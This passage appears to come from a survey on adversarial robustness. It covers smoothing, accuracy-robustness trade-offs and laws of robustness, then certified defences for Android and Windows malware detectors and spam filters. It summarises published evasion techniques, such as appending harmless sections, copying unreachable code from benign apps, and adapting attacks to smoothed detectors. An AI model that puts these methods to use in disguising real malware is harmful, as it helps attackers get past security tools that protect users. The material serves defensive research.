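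NIST's list of three recommended methods has no separate entry for Lipschitz-limited networks, and it does not include gradient penalties or defensive distillation. NIST mentions distillation only as a defence that Carlini and Wagner's attack overcame. It also warns that stronger attacks have often broken published defences that researchers had tested against weak ones. Because all three recommended methods trade accuracy for robustness, NIST concludes that designing models that resist evasion while staying accurate "remains an open problem".

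## When the target function is not smooth

Smoothing helps only to the extent that the target function is constant at the scale of the smoothing. In the one-dimensional example, averaging over noise removed the pocket, which was an improvement only because the true label there was positive. If it had been negative, the same averaging would have replaced correct labels with wrong ones. At the extreme, smoothing produces a constant function, whose output no attacker can change but which is useless as a classifier.

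If two inputs with different true labels are a distance D apart, no classifier can label both correctly and keep both labels fixed over a radius greater than D/2, because the point halfway between them would need two labels. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) expresses this limit in terms of slope. Unless the margins are tiny, a classifier that fits two close training points of different classes must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

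### How far apart the classes are

Classes that lie far apart leave room for a classifier that is both accurate and robust, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call data r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier gives each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

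and chooses the class with the lowest score. An input's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class stays below 1 and the others stay above it. The label is therefore correct everywhere within r of every input. The slope of each score never exceeds 1/r, because the distance to a set cannot change faster than the input moves. The target function may still switch abruptly from one class to another, as long as it does so in the empty space between them.

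Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four image datasets, using the max norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet has nine classes drawn from ImageNet. A classifier can be fully accurate and robust only if the separation is at least twice the attack budget.

| Dataset | Twice the usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
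|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances are large enough, although Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few faulty examples. One SVHN photograph, for instance, appeared twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5.

These distances are weaker evidence about the target function than they appear. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the closest training images with different labels were still 0.231 apart on MNIST and 0.125 apart on CIFAR-10, more than twice the budget in both cases. The theorem would therefore guarantee an accurate and robust classifier for random labels on those images, although nobody could learn to predict such labels for new images. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image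 to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. The images are far apart mainly because there are few of them in a very large space.

The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible member of each class, but a real classifier has only training examples. A new image may be 0.45 from the nearest training image of its own class and 0.48 from the nearest training image of another class. A classifier using those distances would be guaranteed to keep the same label only within 0.015 of the new image, which is half the difference between the two distances.

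To check that neural networks could represent a suitable function, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled every test image correctly and resisted attack on 99.99% of them. Such networks can therefore fit these images robustly, but this result does not show that training can find a function that also works on unseen images.

### Why trained networks still lose accuracy

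Gradient penalties, noise averaging and adversarial training tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. To find out why, Yang and colleagues compared several training methods. One of them, TRADES, penalises the difference between a network's output on an image and its output on a nearby image chosen to make that difference large. The researchers estimated each network's slope by searching around each test image for the largest change in output per unit of change in input, then averaging the results. They used a ten-step projected gradient search as the attack.

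| Training, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy under attack at 0.031 | Estimated slope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |
| The same with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8.1 |

The adversarially trained network resisted attack on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images. Since it was both accurate and robust on the training images, closeness between the classes cannot explain its failures on new ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods generalise poorly and that the loss of accuracy is not inherent in the task.

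Results on SVHN with dropout, a standard way of improving generalisation, supported this explanation. Adding dropout to training with a moderate TRADES penalty raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and dropout made adversarial training slightly less robust.

Extra smoothness sometimes reduced both accuracy and robustness. On a small MNIST network, strengthening the TRADES penalty sixfold cut the estimated slope from 9.7 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.5% and accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The slope alone did not predict robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and adversarial training gave similar slopes, but the adversarially trained network resisted attack on twice as many images. Robustness also depends on the margins, which this comparison did not account for.

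Robust learning may need more data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies well-separated classes for which the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on the number of features. But robustness on these classes can require more examples as the number of features grows.

This is consistent with *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018), which proves that an attacker does not increase the VC-dimension of linear classifiers. The VC-dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, and it determines how much data is enough for any data source. For linear classifiers with d features it is d + 1, with or without an attacker. This guarantee covers every source and already grows with d, so ordinary learning can still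 be much easier than robust learning for particular sources. The paper also constructs families of classifiers whose VC-dimension becomes much larger or much smaller when there is an attacker.

### Accuracy that comes from fragile features

Unlimited data would not always remove the conflict. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues construct a task in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to evade. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed, with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

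With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. The average therefore predicts the label much better than the strong feature does.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average of the weak features then has the right sign about 0.1% of the time, while the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, keeps its sign. The two scores have the same slope, because changing every feature by some amount shifts either score by at most that amount. They differ in their margins, which are typically 0.03 for the average and always 1 for the strong feature.

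Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer combination of features escapes the problem. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

δ · p/(1 − p),

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore resist at most 19% of attacks, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%.

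An attacked input can look exactly like an ordinary input of the other class. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of these cases right by following the weak features. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result has the same distribution as those rare cases but the opposite label, so the classifier must get at least four-fifths of such attacked inputs wrong. Under attack, it therefore classifies at most one-fifth of the 95% correctly, or 19% of all inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

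The two papers differ on whether a gap separates the classes. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the normal distributions have no limits and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so any combination of features can occur with either label and there is no gap. Yang and colleagues point this out and argue that real images are different, citing the distances they measured.

But those measurements could not have revealed this kind of conflict. Suppose someone drew 60,000 examples from the task above with its 10,000 weak features. Two unrelated examples would almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, so even the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart. The attacker moves each feature by only 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the separation test, even though accuracy and robustness would conflict as severely as before.

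It matters whether the features that provide the last few points of accuracy stay reliable under small changes. Tsipras and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on MNIST. When they restricted ordinary training to the pixels most closely related to the label, the classifier was fairly robust without adversarial training. Adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but made it less robust. They also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when networks trained on the whole dataset. This fits their explanation, since a network needs many examples to learn to use weak features.

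Fine distinctions between classes probably make the conflict worse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. On one of their fitted curves, the max-norm change an attack needs falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. They suggest that a network has to be more sensitive to tell similar dog breeds apart, which also helps attackers. The networks differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, the separation Yang and colleagues measured between nine broad classes is weak evidence of how far apart ImageNet's full thousand classes are.

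### Whether a small model can be smooth

A classifier may also fail because its family of functions is too simple to match the target function. In their 2016 survey, Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a true boundary that is nearly straight where most of the data lie but sharply curved in one sparse corner. A linear classifier is accurate on average, but an attacker can evade it by moving inputs into the corner. Training on examples from the corner would not fix this, because no straight line fits the boundary there.

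Papernot and colleagues measure such an attack by α, the amount by which the loss on attacked inputs exceeds the loss on ordinary ones when the defender uses the best available function for each. If an attacker is present with probability q, the expected loss of any classifier in the family is at least the best ordinary loss plus q · α. With q = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the expected loss is at least 0.02 above the best ordinary loss. They conclude that the defender needs a richer family of functions.

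The theorem Papernot and colleagues offer in support assumes much of its conclusion. It defines a richer family as one whose loss is lower by some amount β on every distribution of inputs, then shows that using this family reduces the loss by β. The theorem also assumes that the attacker keeps using the attack designed for the simpler family. They add that a richer family needs more data to avoid overfitting. Overfitting also limited the larger LipNeXt networks on CIFAR-10.

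Bubeck and Sellke (2021) give a more precise argument for large models in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a model with p parameters is trained on n examples with d features each, and that the labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, a model with 10,000 parameters could fit the labels only with a slope of order 10. Reducing the slope to order 1 would take about a million parameters. In general, a smooth fit needs d times as many parameters as there are examples.

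The proof starts with a single function whose slope is at most L. For many input distributions of high dimension d, such a function stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. But to fit random labels of +1 and −1, it has to be near +1 on about half the examples and near −1 on the rest. At least one of these values is rare, with a probability of roughly exp(−d/L²) or less. The chance that the function fits all n examples is therefore about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) appreciably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

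The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The labels must be noisy, and the model must fit part of the noise. Without noise, a small family might already contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.
- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy it.
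- The parameters must not be enormous, and small changes to them must have a limited effect on the function. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law.

The bound is nearly the best possible. When the training inputs are far apart, a function can have a smooth bump of the right height at each one. Storing the positions and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers. However, this function outputs zero away from the training examples, so although it is smooth and fits the data, it does not generalize to new inputs.

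A defender can avoid the bound by not fitting the noise, for instance by stopping training early. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation, which compresses a large network into a small one, can weaken the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network, unless that network is exponentially large.

Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. If MNIST's 60,000 training images vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways, the law predicts that a network needs one to ten million parameters. A similar estimate for ImageNet gives 10 to 100 billion, while the robustly trained networks of the time had at most about one billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative. The number of independent ways the images vary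 is a guess, and the experiments measured accuracy under max-norm attacks, whereas the theorem concerns the slope under straight-line distance.

### Later versions of the law

Dropping the conditions weakens the bound. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, first removed the assumption about how the inputs are distributed. For any bounded inputs, the minimum slope is then of order √(n/p), without the factor of d. They also proved a bound that grows as n^(1/d) and does not depend on the number of parameters. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, n^(1/d) is only about 1.01, so this bound hardly limits how smooth a model of such images can be.

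Two papers from 2026 clarify when the original form holds. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey it, up to a logarithmic factor, however large their weights are. A network with m units that fits n training examples must have a slope at least of order √(n/m), so a smooth fit needs about one unit per example. Each ReLU unit puts a crease in the function along a flat surface, and creases on different surfaces cannot cancel. If the whole function has a slope of at most L, no crease can change the slope by more than 2L. Large weights therefore do not let these networks represent any additional smooth functions. Apart from the logarithmic factor, the proof settles the ReLU case of a conjecture that predates Bubeck and Sellke's theorem. It does not settle the conjecture for smooth activation functions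 in general.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to inputs with more extreme values than isoperimetry allows. The original bound holds as long as a measure of the model's complexity, roughly its number of parameters times a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For much larger models, the guaranteed slope falls in proportion to 1/p instead of 1/√p, so the bound requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit, instead of nd. Peter shows that for some distributions no proof could avoid this weakening.

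Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a model is smooth, either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that models combining fixed random features stay sensitive at every size. Another type of model they studied becomes robust once it has about nd parameters.

A smooth fit to the training data also does not ensure robustness on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left this connection open, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can have the first without the second. Suppose noise in the labels makes a mean squared error of at least 0.25 unavoidable on new inputs, but a model has fitted its training labels with an error of only 0.04. If an attack can change the output by at most 0.1, the training error under attack is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. The test error is at least 0.25 even without an attack. Making the model smoother would make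 it look more robust on the training data, but could not bring its test error below 0.25.

More and colleagues also derive slope bounds from this gap. Their general analysis again gives a bound of order n^(1/d). For functions with small errors, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. These results link robustness on new data to the law, but do not give a practical estimate of how large an image classifier needs to be.

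### Ignoring changes that alter the true label

A classifier can also be so insensitive to changes in its input that it keeps the same label when the correct label changes. Training for robustness encourages this when the attack budget is large enough to include input changes that alter the correct label.

The distance between classes in MNIST limits the attack budget a classifier can withstand. The two closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart in the max norm, so the image halfway between them is less than 0.37 from each. At a budget of 0.4, an attacker can turn either digit into that image, so no classifier can be correct and robust on both. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

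Even a smaller budget may be too large, because the target function's boundary can be much closer than the nearest example of another class. Erasing a few strokes can turn an 8 into a 3 that appears nowhere in the dataset. Changing ten pixels from white to black can create a different digit, and the change has a straight-line length of about 3.2. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.11 adds only faint noise, but its length is about 3.1, so a budget based on straight-line distance barely distinguishes the two.

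Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues called this problem excessive invariance in 2018. Using networks that can be run backwards, they constructed images with very different content that received the same class scores. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Jacobsen and colleagues compared robust classifiers with human labellers. They altered MNIST digits to change what a person would see, while staying within the size of change that the classifiers were designed to resist. The labellers assigned many of the altered digits to a new class, but the classifiers kept the original label.

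Some of those classifiers had certificates for this budget. When a digit's true label changed, the certificate guaranteed that the classifier would keep its original label, which was now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this opposite error more common. They attribute it to features that predict the label well in the dataset but stay the same under changes large enough to alter what the image shows. A classifier can rely on such features and still score well on both ordinary and robust accuracy, because the usual tests assume that the true label never changes within the budget.

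These results make the separation between classes less reassuring. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers only images in the dataset, so it would allow a radius of almost 0.37 on MNIST, but a person may see a different digit after a much smaller change. The safe amount of smoothing depends on the distance to the target function's boundary, which varies with the input and the direction of the change. A single radius can therefore be too large for an ambiguous 7 and needlessly small for a clear 0. Choosing a radius is even harder for files and messages, because changing one instruction or word can change the correct label.

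## Smoothing in malware and spam filters

Malware and spam filters are a natural test of smoothing because attackers were evading them long before researchers altered photographs to fool neural networks. Smoothing's main assumption is that an attacker's changes will be small by some measure of distance. This assumption is harder to defend for programs and emails, where an attacker can make changes that are very large by any such measure with almost no effort.

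### Large changes at little cost

Drebin, a detector of Android malware, describes an app by yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages or contains a particular web address. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) uses 129,013 apps and 545,333 such features, of which an average app has 48. Each feature is either 0 or 1, so any attack that changes a feature has a max norm of 1, and a max-norm budget allows either any set of changes or none. The input gradient is also a less reliable guide for the attacker, because it describes the effect of a tiny change and the attacker has to change a feature by a full 1.

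The attacker's changes must also keep the app working. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) explains that adding features is usually safe. An attacker can declare an extra permission in the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions, or put a web address in code that never runs. Removing features is harder, because an app that gives up a permission loses whatever depended on it. Hiding a system call means encrypting it and decrypting it while the app runs, and one mistake can break the app. Changing ten features may therefore take a few lines of text or a risky rewrite, depending on the features chosen.

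Other detectors read a program's raw bytes. For these, *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. Adding Gaussian noise to bytes makes no sense because their values are codes, and comparing files position by position doesn't work well because inserting one byte at the start shifts all the others.

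Even edit distance is a poor guide to how hard a change is for the attacker. One tested attack alters 17 bytes of a typical file, all in the header. Another, called GAMMA, appends sections copied from harmless programs. It typically adds about 2.1 million bytes, but the malware still works because it never uses them.

### Spreading the weight over many features

Demontis and colleagues tried to make Drebin, a linear SVM with a threshold of zero, harder to evade by limiting its weights. Each feature is either 0 or 1, so changing one lowers the score by at most the largest absolute weight. Spreading the weights more evenly should therefore help against an attacker who can change only a few features, as it did in Russu's tests on digits and spam.

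In their tests, the largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in the protected version, called Sec-SVM. Suppose both give a malicious app a score of 5. An attacker could reach the threshold with two changes against the ordinary SVM, but would need at least ten against Sec-SVM. This advantage depends on the starting score, since smaller weights can also lower that score.

Sec-SVM minimises the usual SVM objective but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit. Each training step updates the weights using a gradient computed from a small random sample of apps, then resets any weight that has passed a limit to that limit. Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by testing candidates on held-back training data. They scored each candidate by its ordinary detection rate plus 0.01 times its average detection rate under simulated attacks of increasing size. Because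 the factor was small, they did not sacrifice much ordinary detection for security.

Demontis and colleagues trained the classifiers on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative features, and repeated the experiment ten times. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of harmless apps caused false alarms. Without an attack, the best classifier in the comparison, an average of 50 SVMs, detected over 96% of malware, and Sec-SVM did only slightly worse. When the attacker knew the weights, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to that level only after 15. They describe this as an improvement of about ten times, although these figures give a ratio of 7.5.

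The attacks on Sec-SVM also made different changes to the apps. Tuning had allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a harmless app, so removing signs of malware became more useful than adding harmless ones. This helps the defender, because removing features is harder than adding them.

Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who did not know the classifier and made malware imitate the features of harmless apps. This took more changes, but after enough of them the two kinds of app had almost the same features, so no classifier using those features could separate them accurately, however evenly it spread its weights.

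### Distillation on Android malware

Grosse and colleagues tested defensive distillation on neural networks that used Drebin's features. Their attack adds the manifest feature that most increases the probability of a "harmless" label, recalculates the gradients and repeats, up to a limit of 20 additions. Against networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, it allowed 63% to 69% of the malware that the networks had originally caught to evade detection, depending on the share of malware in the training batches.

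In the best case, distillation reduced the evasion rate from 64% to 38.5%. The improvement was much smaller than in the original tests on images. The distilled networks also missed considerably more malware when nobody was attacking them. For one network, false alarms rose from 4% to 6.4% of harmless apps.

Even the smaller improvement may be partly due to gradient masking. The attack stops when it finds no permitted feature that would increase the probability of "harmless", so a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero would be recorded as a failed attack. Grosse and colleagues did not report attacks transferred from an undistilled network, which could have revealed masking. The 38.5% is therefore a lower limit on how much of the malware an attacker could disguise with 20 additions.

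*Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* (2017) reports a similar test on a classifier that uses data recorded while programs run. Distillation at a temperature of 10 made adversarial changes much less effective, but gradient masking could explain this result too.

Grosse and colleagues also tried training networks on fewer features, which usually made evasion easier. When they used only features from the manifest, the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time. They attributed this to each remaining feature having more influence on the result, which agrees with the case for even weights. However, the manifest-only network also had a special disadvantage, because the attacker could add any of the features it used.

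### Voting over files with most bytes deleted

Randomised smoothing can work on files if random deletion replaces random noise. RS-Del makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability p, classifies what remains and takes a vote.

Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. With probability pʳ, random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining bytes are the same as if the attacker had done nothing. At worst, the attacker wins every other vote, so the share of correct votes falls by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was μ before the attack, the label cannot change as long as

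μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2.

With p = 0.995 and a unanimous vote, this holds for up to 138 bytes. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. As with Gaussian noise, the defender estimates μ by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

They applied the method to MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and tested it on 13,904 Windows programs, about half of them malicious:

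| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the detector correctly labelled and certified 91% of files at a radius of 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector stays accurate because some signs of malware, such as how often each byte value occurs, remain visible in a small sample. Together, a thousand copies also include nearly all of the file. On a second collection, however, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

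A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file but is still useful against some attacks. Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for YARA, a widely used tool that searches files for known patterns, and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could evade most of those rules with a change small enough for the smoothed detector to withstand.

The defender can also give malicious files more protection than harmless ones, since few people want a harmless program to look like malware. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to flag a file from 50% to 5%, while making each vote stricter to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median certified radius rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 bytes for harmless ones. The detector still missed about 7% of malware.

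*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text by deleting a larger share of the words in longer messages. One version for email deletes 90% of the words, on average, in messages of up to 230 words. In longer messages it deletes more, keeping about 23 words on average, so a 460-word message loses about 95%. A spammer can change the deletion rate by making the message longer, so the new proof has to compare votes taken at different rates.

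On 2,378 emails from the SpamAssassin collection, this version was 97.7% accurate and had an average certified radius of 6.25 words, compared with 5.03 words for a fixed 90% deletion rate. Raising the minimum deletion rate to 95% increased the radius to 11.58 words with almost no loss of accuracy. That protects against a spammer who misspells a few words typical of spam, but not one who pastes in a paragraph of ordinary text.

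Other designs suit narrower kinds of attack. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists CertRob, which applies randomised smoothing to PDF malware, and DRSM, a certified version of MalConv. DRSM divides a file into chunks and takes a vote from each, so an attack confined to one part of the file affects few votes. According to the RS-Del paper, however, many published attacks are not confined to one part.

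### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Huang and colleagues also ran published attacks that make much larger changes than RS-Del can certify. They set the deletion rate to 97%, which certifies at most 22 bytes, and used 500 malicious files from the first collection and 100 from the second. The table gives the share of detected files that each attack disguised, with the first collection's result before the second's:

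| Attack | Typical change | Success without smoothing | Success with smoothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moving blocks of code | 17 KB | 73.8%, 94.1% | 56.7%, 74.5% |
| Overwriting unused bytes | 35 KB | 57.9%, 96.0% | 85.3%, 43.9% |
| Appending parts of harmless files (GAMMA) | 2.1 MB | 99.2%, 76.2% | 54.1%, 100% |

Smoothing made the detector harder to evade in four of these six comparisons and easier in the other two. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two largest attacks can overwhelm the signs of malware, much as spammers add harmless words to hide the signs of spam. Deletion offers little protection against this because it leaves the proportion of harmless content unchanged. If an attacker appends 2.1 MB of harmless content to a 250 KB program, only about a tenth of the bytes in each shortened copy come from the original program.

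The results for moving code also depend heavily on whether the attack is adapted to the smoothed detector. When Huang and colleagues prepared altered files against the ordinary detector and submitted them to the smoothed one, at most 0.4% evaded it. They then replaced the votes with averaged probabilities in the attack, which gave it a usable gradient, and its success rate rose to the figures in the table.

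### Smoothing as a first layer

Smoothing might still be useful if it forces attackers to make changes that something else can detect. Altering 15 features instead of two could break an app or leave obvious traces. Demontis and colleagues make this argument for Sec-SVM, which they designed to stop attacks that leave little evidence of tampering.

The argument works only if smoothing increases the smallest change that evades the classifier, which masking a gradient does not do. Larger changes must also be easier to notice, and the evidence from Android is discouraging. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (2019) describes an attack that copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. The attack puts each piece behind a condition that is always false but hard for a program analyser to resolve, so the copied code never runs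 and the malware behaves as before. Drebin's input, however, now includes the features of the harmless code.

The attack evaded both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM every time, except when the researchers' code-analysis software failed. Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but one piece of code can add many features at once. In statistics describing the whole app, malware altered to evade Sec-SVM differed little from malware altered to evade the ordinary SVM. Most of the altered malware stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps. Counting changed features therefore overstated how much harder Sec-SVM made the attack.

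Training on simulated attacks can mislead in a similar way. Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained Android detectors on attacks that altered only the list of features. The retraining was less effective, or completely ineffective, against attacks that altered the apps themselves.

A second check also has to work against attackers who know about it. Early versions of the code-copying attack tended to add too many permissions, which could have given the malware away. The researchers made the search reject any code that would add more than one permission, or any permission that Android lists as dangerous, and the attack still succeeded. They did not test the altered apps against a separate detector, so a good one might have caught some. But in 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors of adversarial images and got past all of them, designing new attacks where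 necessary.

A check is more likely to help if it measures something the attacker cannot easily imitate. Observing an app while it runs is promising against copied code, because that code never runs and the malicious behaviour remains. An attacker can much more easily satisfy a check on file size or the number of permissions.

Each extra layer can also cause false alarms. Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless files. Among 100,000 files, it raises about 500 false alarms, but only 100 files are malicious. A second check with the same error rate could bring the total to nearly 1,000 if it flags different harmless files. The defender can avoid this by making both checks less sensitive, but then they will miss more malware. Sec-SVM already missed more in the code-copying study, where it detected 4,108 of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps, compared with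 5,330 for the ordinary SVM.

Smoothing by deletion adds a lot of computing time. Certifying the 13,904 Windows programs with 95% of their bytes deleted took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, while the ordinary detector classified them all in five minutes. Huang and colleagues had not optimised the code, and a prediction without a certificate needs only a fifth as many copies. A company could still reserve the method for suspicious files, but it would then not be a first layer of defence, which has to examine every file.

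### When the attack is automated

Automated tools have made defences that only increase the attacker's effort less useful. If someone has to rewrite each malicious program by hand, raising the number of changes from two to 15 may make the attack unprofitable. An automated tool can make the extra changes with little extra effort. Inserting the copied code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. The attacker can also reuse the same collection of harmless code until the detector's weights change substantially.

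Making evasion take more effort can still help against attackers who rely on old tools, cannot query the detector or have little time before it changes. Demontis and colleagues recommend retraining often on varied data so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date. This protection lasts only until the attacker trains a new surrogate model or adjusts the search.

Some detectors instead try to make additional changes useless to the attacker. In a monotonic classifier, adding a feature can never make a file look less malicious, so copying in harmless code does not help. *Intriguing Properties* cites a monotonic detector for Windows malware that caused many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. It also suggests that inserting a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app might evade such a detector. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes using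 only features that attackers cannot alter freely, however many changes they make. This approach does not assume that changes are small, but the paper's experiments found a trade-off between robustness and detection.
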